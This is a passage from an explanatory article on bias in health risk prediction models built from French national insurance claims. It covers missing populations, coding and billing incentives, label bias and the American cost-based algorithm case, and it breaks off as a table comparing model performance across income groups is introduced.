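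Taiwan's single insurer covers more than 99% of residents, and the government pays the premiums of low-income households. Foreigners with a residence permit join when they start a job or, if they don't have one, after six months. Migrant workers who leave their employer without permission can lose the permit and, with it, their insurance.

In Japan, the poorest people are at risk of being left out. Nearly 2% of the population is on public assistance, and most of these people leave ordinary health insurance and have their care paid for by a welfare programme. The national claims database grew out of insurance claims, and for years it left out bills paid by welfare alone. Foreigners who stay for more than three months generally have to enrol in health insurance, but undocumented migrants can't.

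A national claims database could cover about 98% of the population, as the French one does, and still lack most of the country's poorest people. The coverage percentage alone doesn't show whether the missing people are members of parliament or people on welfare.

### How much can a small gap matter?

In 2018 the Harvard statistician Xiao-Li Meng published an identity that shows how far an average can be wrong when some people are missing from the data:

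error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here f is the share of people the data cover, σ is the standard deviation of the outcome, which measures how much it varies between people, and ρ is the correlation between being covered and having the outcome. This correlation is zero if the missing people are like everyone else, and negative if they are sicker.

For a disease that affects 10% of people, σ is 0.3. If ρ is −0.05, a very weak correlation, and the data cover 99% of people, the error is −0.05 × 0.1005 × 0.3, or about −0.15 percentage points. The data would show a prevalence of 9.85% instead of 10%, which hardly matters for most purposes.

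In a subgroup with the same prevalence and correlation but only 60% of its members in the data, the square root rises from 0.1 to 0.82, and the error grows to about 1.2 points. The data show a prevalence of 8.8%, which understates the true figure by about one-eighth.

This is the same error as in the earlier formula, (1 − c) × (r_in − r_out), written in terms of a correlation. At 99% coverage, as in the national case, a correlation of −0.05 means that about 25% of the missing people have the disease, compared with just under 10% of the people in the data. At 60% coverage, as in the subgroup, the same correlation means only 11.8% compared with 8.8%. The subgroup example therefore assumes a small difference. If the difference were about 15 points, as in the national case, the error would be 6 points.

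Meng also used the identity to compare large, incomplete datasets with small random samples. With these numbers, the national average is about as accurate as one from a random sample of 40,000 people, even if the database contains 67 million. The subgroup's average is about as accurate as one from a random sample of 600.

Nobody knows the true ρ for the SNDS, because calculating it requires data on the health of the people who are missing. For many groups we don't know f either. The database has no information on race or ethnicity, as *High-dose use of pregabalin and gabapentin in France* (2025) notes, so we can't tell from the claims alone what share of an ethnic minority it includes. For undocumented migrants, 60% may be optimistic, because many of those eligible for AME don't have it.

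Meng's identity concerns averages, not a model's predictions for individuals. A score uses a person's age, sex and past care, so if the missing people have the same risk as covered people who match them on all three, the score can be right for them even though the average in the data is too low. If they are sicker than those covered people, the score will be too low for them as well, but we can't calculate by how much from the identity.

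And someone with no record gets no score at all. No threshold, however low, will flag Karim.

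## How do billing rules and access to care shape the records?

People with the same illness can have very different records. For example, suppose four neighbours have type 2 diabetes. Alice broke her hip last year, and the hospital coded her diabetes along with the fracture. Bernard has ALD for his diabetes, which puts the diagnosis in his claims. Chantal collects metformin, a diabetes drug, every month, but her record contains no diagnosis. Denis hasn't seen a doctor for years and doesn't know he is ill.

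Who ends up with which record probably depends on income, work and distance from a doctor as well as chance. If it depended on chance alone, a risk score would be less accurate for everyone but wouldn't favour any group. The billing rules are well documented, but their effects on social groups are harder to establish.

### Diagnoses come mainly from hospitals

GPs' claims don't include diagnoses, so most diagnosis codes come from hospital stays. In the data that Haugomat and colleagues used, half of the people had no diagnosis codes, and the other half had about 25 each.

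This makes people who manage an illness outside hospital look healthier than equally ill people who have been in one. Alice's diabetes is in the data because she fell. If she hadn't fallen, her record would look like Chantal's.

It is unclear which social group this hurts. Someone with a good GP may avoid hospital for years and never get a diagnosis code, while someone who puts off care may arrive at the emergency department and get several. The poorer patient could then have the more detailed record, but only after the illness had become serious. That information would come too late for a score meant for early prevention.

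### Long-term illness status

ALD is meant to ease financial hardship, according to *Ten years preceding a diagnosis of neurodegenerative disease in Europe and Australia*. A doctor normally sends in the request, and a medical adviser at the insurer decides. The diagnosis therefore enters the claims when someone applies for ALD, which may be long after the illness began.

ALD status is worth more to some patients than to others. Suppose Chantal has top-up insurance that already pays her share of each bill. She gains little from the status, so she and her GP may never apply for it. Bernard has the same disease but no top-up insurance, so he applies and saves money every month. Only Bernard's claims then contain a diagnosis. People without a regular doctor may also miss out because nobody makes the request for them. This reasoning is based on the incentives, not on measured rates of take-up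 among rich and poor.

Researchers' choices can also hide a patient's ALD status. Haugomat and colleagues' data began on 1 January 2018, and they counted an ALD diagnosis only if it was dated after that day. If Bernard obtained his status in 2012 and has never been in hospital for his diabetes, their models have no diabetes diagnosis for him either.

### Payment per stay

The final 3 in 01M303, the pricing group for Claire's stroke, is a severity level. Recording more complications can raise the level, and the hospital then receives more money for the stay.

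In *Intra-database validation of case-identifying algorithms using reconstituted electronic health records*, Thurin, Bosco-Levy and colleagues (2021) warn that this kind of payment may encourage hospitals to choose codes that maximise income rather than clinical accuracy. They add that audits of coding have become more common, but they do not measure how much French hospitals exaggerate their coding.

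The incentive could affect a risk score twice, because Haugomat and colleagues gave their models both the diagnoses and the pricing groups. The danger for fairness comes from differences between hospitals, since equal exaggeration everywhere would make all patients look a little sicker and hardly change their ranking. A hospital with a large coding department may list every complication, while a small hospital lists only the main ones. If richer and poorer patients tend to use different hospitals, equally sick patients from the two groups will tend to get different scores. This effect is a plausible inference, and its size in France could be anything from trivial to serious.

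### Medicines and tests in place of diagnoses

Researchers can often guess a missing diagnosis from what the insurer paid for. The national insurer does this every year for more than a hundred conditions, using rules that experts wrote. The rules combine up to five years of hospital diagnoses, ALD and disease-specific medicines.

A medicine with only one use is a strong sign of the disease it treats. Haugomat and colleagues compared several sets of inputs for predicting a first hospital stay for glaucoma, an eye disease. The stratified AUC was 0.552, barely better than chance, with the insurer's 127 disease indicators, and 0.894 with two standard indices of illness, one of them based on medicines. The strongest predictor was a class of eye drops that doctors prescribe for glaucoma and little else.

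Other medicines are much less specific. To study hospital stays for epilepsy, the same researchers selected everyone treated with a drug from class N03, the antiepileptics. For years that class included pregabalin, which doctors also prescribe for nerve pain and anxiety. This selection included about 388,000 people from a sample of 10 million, or nearly 4%. Roughly 1% of the population has epilepsy, so many of those selected probably had a different condition.

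Neither kind of clue works for Denis, who has no prescriptions. They also work less well for anyone who sees a doctor but can't afford the medicine or doesn't want to collect it.

### How accurate are these guesses?

To check a rule for identifying cases, researchers need to know who is really ill. The two most important measures are sensitivity, the share of real cases that the rule finds, and positive predictive value, the share of people the rule identifies who are real cases. Sensitivity equals 100% minus the false negative rate.

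French law prohibits researchers from tracing a person's SNDS record back to the medical file, which makes the codes difficult to check. Most earlier French studies therefore took hospital codes from local databases, before the data entered the SNDS, and compared them with patient files or disease registries. According to Thurin and colleagues, these studies found positive predictive values of 80 to 90%, with lower values for more detailed diagnoses.

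Thurin and colleagues wrote one rule to identify relapses of multiple sclerosis and another to identify an advanced form of prostate cancer. For each disease, they drew 100 patients who met the rule and 100 who did not. They turned each patient's claims into a readable medical history, and specialists judged the histories without knowing which patients had met the rule.

The positive predictive value was 95% for multiple sclerosis relapses and 97% for advanced prostate cancer. Sensitivity for advanced prostate cancer was 80%, so the rule missed a fifth of the real cases. It could still be right about 99% of the men it ruled out, because few men with prostate cancer have the advanced form.

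These results probably overstate the rules' accuracy a little, because the researchers adjusted both rules after hearing from the specialists and then recalculated the figures on the same patients. Before the adjustment, the positive predictive value for prostate cancer was 92%. More importantly, the specialists were reading the same claims that the rules used. If a woman with multiple sclerosis has a relapse and stays at home, neither the rules nor the specialists can detect it.

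Sensitivity is the most relevant measure for fairness. A rule could have a positive predictive value of 95% among both rich and poor patients, yet find 90% of the rich patients who have the condition and only 60% of the poor ones. Thurin and colleagues give no results by social group, and 100 cases would be too few for a useful comparison.

### Finding diabetes without diabetes drugs

Claims data contain weaker signs of illness for people whose illness has just begun. In 2019–20, researchers on a European public health project tried to identify new cases of diabetes from French reimbursements without relying on diabetes drugs.

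The researchers needed people whose true condition they knew, so they used CONSTANCES, a French study that invites randomly chosen insured adults aged 18 to 69 to fill in questionnaires and have a medical examination, and links participants to their SNDS records. They counted someone as a new case if the person reported having had diabetes for no more than a year and had first collected a diabetes drug in that year, so someone like Denis would count as healthy.

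This left 81 new cases among 44,659 people. For each person, the researchers calculated about 3,500 numbers from the previous two years of claims, such as how many glucose tests the insurer had paid for. They used 80% of the people for training, including 65 of the cases. Because healthy people far outnumbered the cases, they kept only 65 healthy people, chosen at random, so the algorithm learned from 130 people.

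The researchers kept the 23 most informative variables, with age ranked first. Several others make medical sense, such as tests for blood glucose and for HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar. But the list also included mammograms, chest X-rays, vaccines, penicillin and paracetamol, which the researchers called unusual.

They then tested the algorithm on the remaining 8,931 people, 16 of whom were new cases. It had a sensitivity of 62% and an accuracy of 67%. An algorithm that classified everyone as healthy would have had an accuracy of 99.8%.

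The algorithm flagged 2,921 people, about a third of the test group. Its sensitivity was 62%, so about 10 of them were real cases, which gives a positive predictive value of about 0.3%. New diabetes was only about twice as common among the flagged people as in the whole test group. The algorithm raised so many false alarms partly because it was trained on a sample in which half the people had diabetes.

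The researchers presented the algorithm as a proof of concept and blamed its low accuracy partly on the small number of cases. With 16 cases, the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 82%, a range too wide to allow a comparison between rich and poor people.

The unusual variables suggest where a comparison might reveal problems. Mammograms don't cause diabetes, but women who have them are often in their fifties or sixties and go to appointments, where doctors can notice high blood sugar. The algorithm may partly have learned who gets checked. If so, it would perform worst for people with diabetes who rarely get checked for anything.

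### When the code lists change

A code can also change meaning or disappear while the patients stay the same. The World Health Organization, which maintains the international list of drug classes, has moved pregabalin from the antiepileptics to the painkillers. A rule that selects everyone on an antiepileptic will therefore select different people depending on which edition of the list it uses.

French reimbursement rules change too. In 2011, France stopped granting ALD status to new patients for severe high blood pressure alone. A man who obtained the status in 2010 could have the diagnosis in his claims, while a man who became equally ill in 2012 would not. Hospital data improved around the same time. Before 2010, the insurer's data gave only the month of a hospital stay, which makes it hard to tell whether a prescription came before or after the stay.

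Events outside the insurance system also affect the records. When Haugomat and colleagues predicted lung cancer, Covid-19 tests contributed notably to the predictions, probably because doctors were investigating coughs and breathlessness during the pandemic. The tests will be less useful for prediction now that few people with a cough get one.

The researchers saw a possible effect of such changes when they applied their models to EDP-Santé. They had trained the models on records that began in 2018, but the histories in this sample went back to 2010. The decision-tree model's stratified AUC for predicting death within a year fell from 0.807 on the main test data to 0.770. The researchers suggest that changes in coding and data sources are one reason for the drop, but differences between the people in the two tests may also have contributed.

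A change in codes will mostly affect people who use the care those codes record. Older patients with long histories are more likely to be affected than young ones, and a model could become less accurate for them even if no one changes it.

### A test without a result

French claims don't include test results, but the order alone contains a good deal of information, because a doctor who orders a test usually suspects a problem. Statisticians call this informative presence, meaning that the existence of an entry helps to predict what happens next, whatever the entry contains.

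Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, studied 272 common laboratory tests in the records of 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. These were hospital records with test results, not insurance claims. For 233 of the tests, whether a patient had the test was associated with survival three years later, regardless of the result.

In the same study, the timing of a test predicted survival better than its result did for 118 of 174 tests. Timing included the hour, the day of the week and how often doctors had ordered the test. A normal blood count taken at three in the morning can still be worrying, because healthy people rarely have blood taken in hospital at that hour.

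Sicker people also have more entries in their records. Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014), in *Hidden in plain sight*, studied 10,000 American patients who had received an anaesthetic. Those whom anaesthetists had graded as severely ill had about five times as many days with laboratory results as healthy patients, and nearly seven times as many with medication orders. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* (2026) lists the same problem among the biases in its university hospital data, where testing became more frequent as disease became more severe.

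Haugomat and colleagues' results suggest that informative presence is strong in French claims too. They trained one model on age, sex and just 14 counts, such as how many medicines, laboratory tests and emergency visits a person had per unit of time, without information on which medicines or tests these were. For death within a year, its stratified AUC was 0.760, the same as for a model that used 63 specific categories of diagnoses and medicines. For first hospital stays, averaged over 147 groups of diseases, the count-based model's AUC was higher, at 0.692 against 0.667.

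A model can predict illness moderately well from how much care people get, without knowing what the care was for. But the amount of care depends on access as well as need. A man who lives an hour from the nearest laboratory may have fewer tests than an equally sick man who lives next door to one, and a model can't distinguish him from someone healthier using these counts alone.

### Which codes drove the French predictions?

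Haugomat and colleagues also examined which codes their decision-tree model relied on. They used Shapley values, a method from game theory, to divide each person's predicted risk among the codes in that person's history.

Suppose a model gives a woman a risk of 1% with no codes, 3% with only a painkiller, 2% with only a dental visit and 5% with both. The painkiller contributes 2 percentage points if we add it first and 3 if we add it second. Its Shapley value is the average, 2.5 points. The dental visit contributes 1 point if we add it first and 2 if we add it second, so its value is 1.5. The two values add up to the 4-point rise from 1% to 5%.

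The people in the French data had an average of 367 coded events, so a typical history has 2³⁶⁷ possible combinations, a number with 111 digits, which makes the full calculation impossible. The researchers therefore grouped related codes, which cut the time to about 10 seconds per person, and averaged the results over 1,000 people for each outcome.

The main contributions to the predicted risk of death look sensible. Medicines accounted for about 34% of the prediction and hospital diagnoses for 17%. Visits to doctors and other health professionals generally lowered the predicted risk. The researchers think this is because people close to death get more of their care in hospital.

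The results for endometriosis, in which tissue similar to the lining of the womb grows elsewhere, were stranger. Among women who had already had a pelvic scan, the model predicted who would have a first hospital stay for the disease within a year. Its stratified AUC was 0.779, compared with 0.672 for the best model based on standard variables. Contraceptives and painkillers contributed to the prediction, as a doctor would expect. But dental consultations accounted for 12% of it and dental procedures for 8%, while eye consultations and eye procedures accounted for 7% each.

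The researchers suggest that dental and eye care may be signs of access to care or of social position; a scale and polish is not thought to lead to endometriosis. The hospital stay was probably for surgery, so the model may partly have learned to predict which women get an operation. That would be a problem with the outcome as well as the inputs.

Dental care also contributed to the predictions for lung cancer and for cancers of the mouth, throat and upper airways. The researchers suggest this may reflect access to care or smoking, which is a major cause of these cancers. Dental and eye care also contributed when the model predicted diabetes in people without treatment and acute kidney failure in people without known risk factors. Medical clues are weak in these cases, so social clues are more useful for prediction.

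For cervical cancer, by contrast, a lack of recorded care may have raised predicted risk. No single code stood out, and the stratified AUC was only 0.60. The researchers suspect that the model was partly identifying women who rarely go for screening, and that doctors therefore find these women's cancers later and more often in hospital.

Shapley values show which codes a model used, but not why those codes were useful. The model used dental care to predict endometriosis, and the idea that dental care is a proxy for access to care or income is a hypothesis. Researchers could test it in EDP-Santé by checking whether dental care still helps to predict endometriosis among women with the same income.

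### Useful signals can still be unfair

Haugomat and colleagues argue that such signals are more than noise. They say a forecast can use predictors that aren't causes, and a test order is useful because it reflects a doctor's judgement. They are right about prediction, since removing every trace of access to care would make the models less accurate, perhaps for poor patients as well.

They also acknowledge that when a model predicts cervical cancer from a colposcopy, a close examination of the cervix, the prediction only reflects the fact that a doctor is already looking for the disease. This can make a model seem more successful than it is. BEHRT, the earlier English model, had an average precision score of 0.496 for the diagnoses at a patient's next visit, but only 0.216 for those that were new to the patient. For cancer, the French researchers hid the last three months of each history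 so that the model couldn't rely on the final tests before a diagnosis.

Hiding recent tests doesn't remove the effect of access. Suppose 1,000 people are split into two groups, and 10% of each group are in the early stages of a disease. Doctors order a test for most of the sick people who can easily see a GP, but for few of those who can't.

| | Easy access (800 people) | Poor access (200 people) |
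|---|---|---|
| Sick | 80 | 20 |
| Sick and tested | 60 | 6 |
| Healthy and tested | 72 | 9 |

Having had the test strongly predicts being sick. Of the people tested, 45% are sick, compared with 4% of the others. A prevention programme that calls all 147 tested people would reach 66 of the 100 sick people, compared with about 15 if it called 147 people at random. But the false negative rate is 25% in the group with easy access to care and 70% in the other group.

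The score still helps the people with poor access here, but much less than it helps the other group. It finds 6 of their 20 sick members, while a random draw would find about 3. If doctors had tested only 2 of the 20, the score would have done worse for this group than a random draw, even though its average performance would still have looked excellent.

American evidence shows that models can fail on patients with incomplete records. Huang, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of electronic health records (EHR) data continuity*, linked health records to insurance claims in a network based mainly in Florida to measure how much of each patient's care the health records captured. They then trained models to predict type 2 diabetes. A model trained on patients with more complete records had an AUC of 0.901 for similar patients but only 0.569 for those with less complete records. Training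 on all patients raised the AUC for the latter group to 0.788.

This supports the case for including the whole population, because the model did much better for people with thin records after training on people like them. But Huang and colleagues' work is an unfinished draft, and its patients had thin records because other providers had recorded some of their care, whereas Denis has received no care. The thin records also did not belong mainly to minorities. Black and Hispanic patients were more likely than white patients to have well-filled records, possibly because the network had extra data from Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes.

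Razzano's (2026) review, *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Identifying Social Determinants of Health*, summarises a smaller American study by Juhn and colleagues of children with asthma at a single site. Records were missing for 41% of the poorer children and 24% of the better-off ones. The models' balanced error rate, the average of the false negative and false positive rates, was 1.35 times as high for the poorest quarter as for the rest. Razzano concludes that the gaps in the records cause the bias. They may well do so, but these figures don't prove it, because poorer children's asthma could also be harder to predict for other reasons.

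The evidence for France is more indirect. Haugomat and colleagues suggest that their models may work best for people already in close contact with the health system, and that using them could widen health inequalities. They also suggest that a model that learns how dangerous it is to go without care could help find people who aren't getting it. The cervical cancer result is tentative evidence that this could happen.

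Training BEHRT-SNDS only on people with recorded care on at least five different dates may make this less likely. The rule excluded very few people, but they had the least recorded care, so the model could not learn what usually happens to someone who has seen a doctor twice in four years.

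## What if the outcome being predicted is itself recorded unequally?

A risk score could be unfair even if every patient's history in the SNDS were complete, because the model learns to predict the label, which is only a record of illness. Denis has diabetes that no doctor has found, so his diabetes label is 0, and the model is trained on his history as an example of someone without diabetes.

### What a perfect model learns

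Take a large number of people with the same history, x. Let p(x) be the share of them who fall ill, and s(x) the share of those ill people whose illness reaches the records. Assume that nobody healthy gets a false diagnosis. The share of people with a label of 1 is then:

q(x) = p(x) × s(x)

Training pushes the model's prediction for these people towards the average of their labels, which is q(x). A perfect model with unlimited data therefore learns the true risk multiplied by the chance of being recorded. It can't separate the two, because a 10% risk of an outcome that is recorded 60% of the time produces the same labels as a 6% risk of one that is always recorded.

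Suppose 1,000 people live in towns with plenty of doctors and another 1,000 in towns with few. In each group, 100 people are ill.

| | Plenty of doctors | Few doctors |
|---|---|---|
| True risk | 10% | 10% |
| Chance that an illness is recorded | 90% | 60% |
| Recorded risk | 9% | 6% |
| Prediction if the model can tell the groups apart | 9% | 6% |
| Prediction if it can't | 7.5% | 7.5% |

A model can tell the groups apart without knowing where anyone lives if their histories differ, for example in how often they see a dentist. It then predicts 9% for one group and 6% for the other. With a threshold of 8%, a prevention programme would call everyone in the first group and nobody in the second, although both groups are equally ill.

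A model that can't tell the two groups apart predicts 7.5% for everyone, which underestimates the risk in both groups by 2.5 percentage points. But if an auditor checks the predictions against the records, the model will seem to overestimate risk by 1.5 points in the towns with few doctors, where the records show 6%. If the developers then lower the score for those towns to 6% to match the records, the error there grows to 4 points.

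Other audits can mislead too. Suppose each group has 100 ill people, and the illness is recorded for 90 of them where there are plenty of doctors and 60 where there are few. In both groups, a score flags 70% of the patients whose illness is recorded but only 20% of those whose illness isn't, because their histories contain few claims. An audit based on recorded illness would show a false negative rate of 30% in each group, but the score misses 35 of the 100 ill people in the first group and 50 in the second.

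Missing diagnoses hardly change the AUC, so comparing AUCs between groups does little to reveal them. Unrecorded patients count as non-cases, but they are few compared with the healthy people. If a score has a true AUC of 0.80 in both groups, and recorded and unrecorded patients get similar scores, the measured AUC is about 0.797 in the first group and 0.787 in the second, even though 40% of the second group's illness is unrecorded.

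Real records also contain some false diagnoses. If doctors in the well-served towns wrongly diagnose 1% of healthy people, the recorded risk there rises from 9% to 9.9%, which is close to the true figure only by coincidence. The gap between the groups also widens.

### Why more data doesn't help

Covering more of the population reduces the sampling error discussed earlier but not this error, because p × s doesn't depend on coverage or the number of people. With 1,000 people from the towns with few doctors, the recorded risk of 6% has a margin of error of about 1.5 percentage points. With a million people, the margin falls to about 0.05 points, but the estimate is still centered on 6% rather than on the true risk.

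*More Data Can Lead Us Astray* (2022) defines label bias as a systematic mismatch between the recorded label and the outcome we care about, where the mismatch differs between groups. Random labeling errors don't fit this definition. If 25% of illnesses went unrecorded in every group, the scores would all be too low, but the ranking of patients would stay the same.

Haugomat and colleagues similarly say of the SNDS that larger training sets can improve performance but can also carry over or even amplify biases in the data. Ghassemi and Nsoesie (2022), in *In medicine, how do we machine learn anything real?*, criticise researchers, themselves included, for sometimes treating recorded diagnoses as facts. They add, as Varoquaux does, that better representation is not always enough.

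### Evidence of unequal labels

Diagnoses usually depend on tests, and doctors don't test everyone equally. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (Chang, Sjoding and Wiens, 2022) describes how developers often label untested patients as negative, as if they had been tested and found healthy. If doctors test one group less than another at the same level of risk, more of the less-tested group's sick patients will be wrongly labeled healthy.

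*Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) gives an American example in which the label was a doctor's diagnosis of diabetes. Scores trained on this label underestimated the risk for every group, as the formula predicts when s is below 1. The error was largest for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients, which the paper attributes partly to unequal access to care. A screening programme that relied on these scores would test too few people in every group, especially those three.

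*Access to care improves EHR reliability and clinical risk prediction model performance* (2024) looks at access directly, using data on 134,513 volunteers in the American research programme All of Us rather than national claims. A model predicting type 2 diabetes had a sensitivity 9.4 percentage points lower for people who had delayed care or struggled to afford it. Adding conditions that patients reported themselves raised sensitivity for people with less access by 11.2 points. Sparse patient histories may explain part of the original gap, so we can't attribute all of it to the labels.

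### The American algorithm that predicted cost

The best-known case is a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined it in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. By industry estimates, tools of this kind were applied to about 200 million people a year.

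The algorithm's input was a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, procedures, medicines and costs, but not race. It was trained to predict the total cost of the patient's care in the following year. At the hospital in the study, patients in the top 3% of scores qualified for the programme automatically. The hospital asked doctors to consider the programme for their other patients above the 55th percentile.

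Obermeyer and colleagues obtained the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. They also had a measure of health separate from the label, which outside auditors rarely get. The patients' health records showed their chronic conditions, blood pressure and laboratory results.

Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, where enrolment became automatic, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Across the range of scores, Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia.

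The algorithm was well calibrated for cost in both groups, so an audit against that label would have found almost nothing wrong. Among patients with a median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5%, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

The problem was that Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. They had fewer planned operations and specialist visits, but more emergency visits and dialysis. Expected cost is a patient's need multiplied by what the health system spends per unit of need and, as in the towns example, the algorithm could learn only the product.

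Everyone in the study had insurance, so lack of cover can't explain the gap. The researchers suggest other causes, including transport, work and childcare, discrimination, and Black patients' lower trust in the health system.

### What a different label changed

The researchers first simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally sick. The share of Black patients among those who qualified automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

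This simulation used patients' actual health, which no algorithm knows in advance, so a second experiment gives a better idea of what developers could achieve. The researchers trained three new models in the same way, each on a different label. The table describes the 3% of patients with the highest scores from each model. "Avoidable cost" means the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in this group |
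|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Training the model to predict chronic conditions instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of selected patients who were Black, but the selected patients accounted for less of the total spending. An insurer forecasting its bills would rightly prefer the model that predicts cost, while a programme for the sickest patients should use the one that predicts chronic conditions.

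The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million commercially insured patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, and changed nothing else in the method. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

The new labels aren't perfect either. The count of chronic conditions leaves out any that haven't been diagnosed, such as a patient's undetected high blood pressure. If diagnoses are missed more often in Black patients, the study understates how much sicker they were, and a model trained on the count will still underestimate their needs.

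### What has happened since

In 2019 Obermeyer and colleagues were working with the manufacturer, without pay, to include better measures of health in a future version. How far the industry has come was still an open question in June 2026, when Obermeyer discussed it on KFF's podcast *Is AI (Still) Biased?* (2026).

*Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) uses the same case to examine which inputs a model should have. It compares a complex model with a simpler one and concludes that leaving out some predictors can improve both accuracy and equity when developers have only a proxy label, such as cost.

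As noted earlier, removing every trace of access to care would make the French models less accurate at predicting the recorded outcome. Dental visits, for example, may help a model predict which women will have surgery for endometriosis, so removing them would make those predictions worse. But if dental visits mainly indicate which women can get an operation, removing them could make the model better at finding women who need one. A predictor that indicates both illness and access is harder to judge, and removing it could do harm.

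The American patients all had commercial insurance or Medicare, the public scheme mainly for older people. Their data came from one hospital, not national claims, so the 46.5% and the $1,801 don't measure the size of any gap in France. French insurance covers nearly everyone, and ALD lowers what many of the sickest patients pay for care, which might make the gap smaller. Nobody can repeat the comparison between Black and White patients using French claims, because the SNDS doesn't record race. But the mechanism requires only that equally sick people receive different amounts of care, as happened among the American patients even though they were all insured.

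### Cost and emergency admission as labels

French developers have several labels to choose from, and each is suited to different purposes.

Cost is an attractive outcome to predict because claims databases exist to record it, and the SNDS has the price of almost every reimbursed service. But it is a flawed measure of health, as the American study showed, because an untreated illness costs nothing until it becomes an emergency. Cost also reflects prices, so someone on a new and expensive medicine can look sicker than someone whose equally serious disease responds to a cheap one.

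Emergency admissions depend less on having a good GP, because someone having a heart attack doesn't need a referral. Using them as the outcome may even reverse the direction of the bias. In the American sample, Black patients had fewer outpatient visits than White patients (4.3 a year against 4.9) but more emergency visits (0.35 against 0.19). They had more emergency visits partly because they were sicker, but people who can't easily see a doctor may also end up in an emergency department with problems that a GP could have treated.

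A model trained on emergency admissions would then give these people higher scores than equally ill people with a good GP. The higher scores would be correct for a programme meant to prevent emergencies, since these people are more likely to have one, but would be biased in their favour if used to estimate who has a disease. The label still leaves out anyone who stays at home, like the man who has a stroke and never reaches a hospital.

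### When "new disease" means a first hospital diagnosis

Haugomat and colleagues chose their main label, a first hospital stay for a given group of diseases, to approximate the start of a new disease. They counted only the main diagnosis, which is the reason for the stay, and a related diagnosis, which can make the main one more specific.

None of the four neighbours with type 2 diabetes counts as a case under this definition. Alice's hospital coded her diabetes, but she was there for a broken hip. Bernard's diagnosis comes from his ALD status, Chantal's records show only metformin, and Denis has no record of the disease. If Bernard goes into hospital for his diabetes next year, he will count as a new case, although he has been ill for years.

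The researchers knew about this problem and built a stricter label for diabetes, which excluded people already taking diabetes drugs. It identified 1,576 new cases of type 2 diabetes among 10 million people, or fewer than 2 in 10,000. The earlier study based on CONSTANCES had about 18 new cases per 10,000 people. The two studies covered different ages and defined cases differently, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the hospital label misses most new diabetes. Haugomat and colleagues say that it captures the more severe cases, which are often diagnosed in a crisis.

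When a label captures so few cases, a small difference in the share it captures from each group can create a large difference in recorded risk. Suppose 12% of new cases among poor people begin with a hospital stay, compared with 8% among rich people. If both groups had the same true risk, the recorded risk would be 50% higher for the poor. This bias would raise poor people's scores, unlike in the towns example. Without a separate measure of illness, we can't tell whether the bias in France raises or lowers them.

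The gaps also differ by disease. For cancers usually diagnosed in hospital, the number of labelled cases is close to the true number of new cases. For breast, prostate and cervical cancer, which are mostly diagnosed or treated outside hospital, the label over-represents severe forms that need a hospital stay at the start. Many women with endometriosis take medicines and never have surgery, so the label never includes them.

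The number of cases depends heavily on how a hospital stay is defined. When the researchers excluded stays without a night in hospital, the count fell by 40% on average. The exclusion removed routine check-ups and planned day surgery, but also some day visits that were useful signs of a new cancer.

When a prevention programme uses a first hospital diagnosis as its label, it tends to identify people whose illness will become serious enough for a hospital, or who can get a hospital appointment. A programme meant to find diabetes early needs to reach people like Denis, but this label includes few of them.

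### Why death is the safest label, but not a perfect one

If Denis dies, his death will almost certainly be recorded, even if he hasn't seen a doctor for ten years. Nobody has to order a test, choose a diagnosis or apply for ALD for that to happen. In the formula, s is close to 1 for nearly everyone, so a model trained on deaths learns something close to the true risk of dying.

The data on deaths still have some gaps. People who have moved abroad can remain in the data as survivors, which makes the risk of death look too low in groups that often emigrate. Causes of death are less complete than deaths, because the SNDS can't match every death certificate to a patient's record. A model that predicts death from cancer therefore has more missing labels than one that predicts death from any cause, and those labels may not be missing equally across groups.

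Access to care also affects who dies. Suppose two women develop the same breast cancer on the same day. One is diagnosed at a screening and survives, while the other is diagnosed too late and dies. Both outcomes are recorded correctly, but they depend on the women's care as well as their cancer. Ghassemi and Nsoesie cite research in which women were disproportionately likely to die of heart attacks, but only when male doctors treated them. A model trained on such deaths would learn the effects of treatment along with those of the disease.

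This is mostly an advantage for a programme that aims to prevent deaths, because the woman with poor access is in more danger and should get a higher score. But risk of death is a poor guide to many other needs. Endometriosis and arthritis can cause years of pain without being fatal, so a score for death would give these patients low priority.

Accurate outcome data also can't make up for sparse care records. A model trained to predict death can estimate the average risk of people with almost no recorded care correctly and still give the sick and the healthy among them nearly the same score.

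Haugomat and colleagues used death as the outcome when they compared their models' performance across income groups, because it can follow from almost any illness. Missing labels are therefore unlikely to explain most of any gap they found, although differences in patients' histories and causes of death could still produce one.

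## Do models trained on French national data predict equally well for rich and poor?

No, they don't, at least when they predict death. In the most direct test so far, Haugomat and colleagues found that their model ranked people by risk less accurately in the poorest tenth of the population than in the richest. The gap was 3.8 AUC points, where a point is 0.01 on the AUC scale. The researchers come from DREES, the statistics department of the French health ministry, and Inria, the national computer science institute. Their result shows that covering nearly everyone didn't make the score equally accurate for everyone, though it's much less clear why.

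### The models

The researchers compared models that use increasing amounts of the same records. The simplest models use a list of known conditions, either the insurer's 127 disease indicators or 63 categories from two standard indices of illness. A slightly richer model adds the 14 counts of how much care a person gets. The next compresses the whole care history into 300 numbers. All of these models use decision trees. The last model, BEHRT-SNDS, is a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots.

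The table gives the stratified AUC of each model for outcomes within a year.

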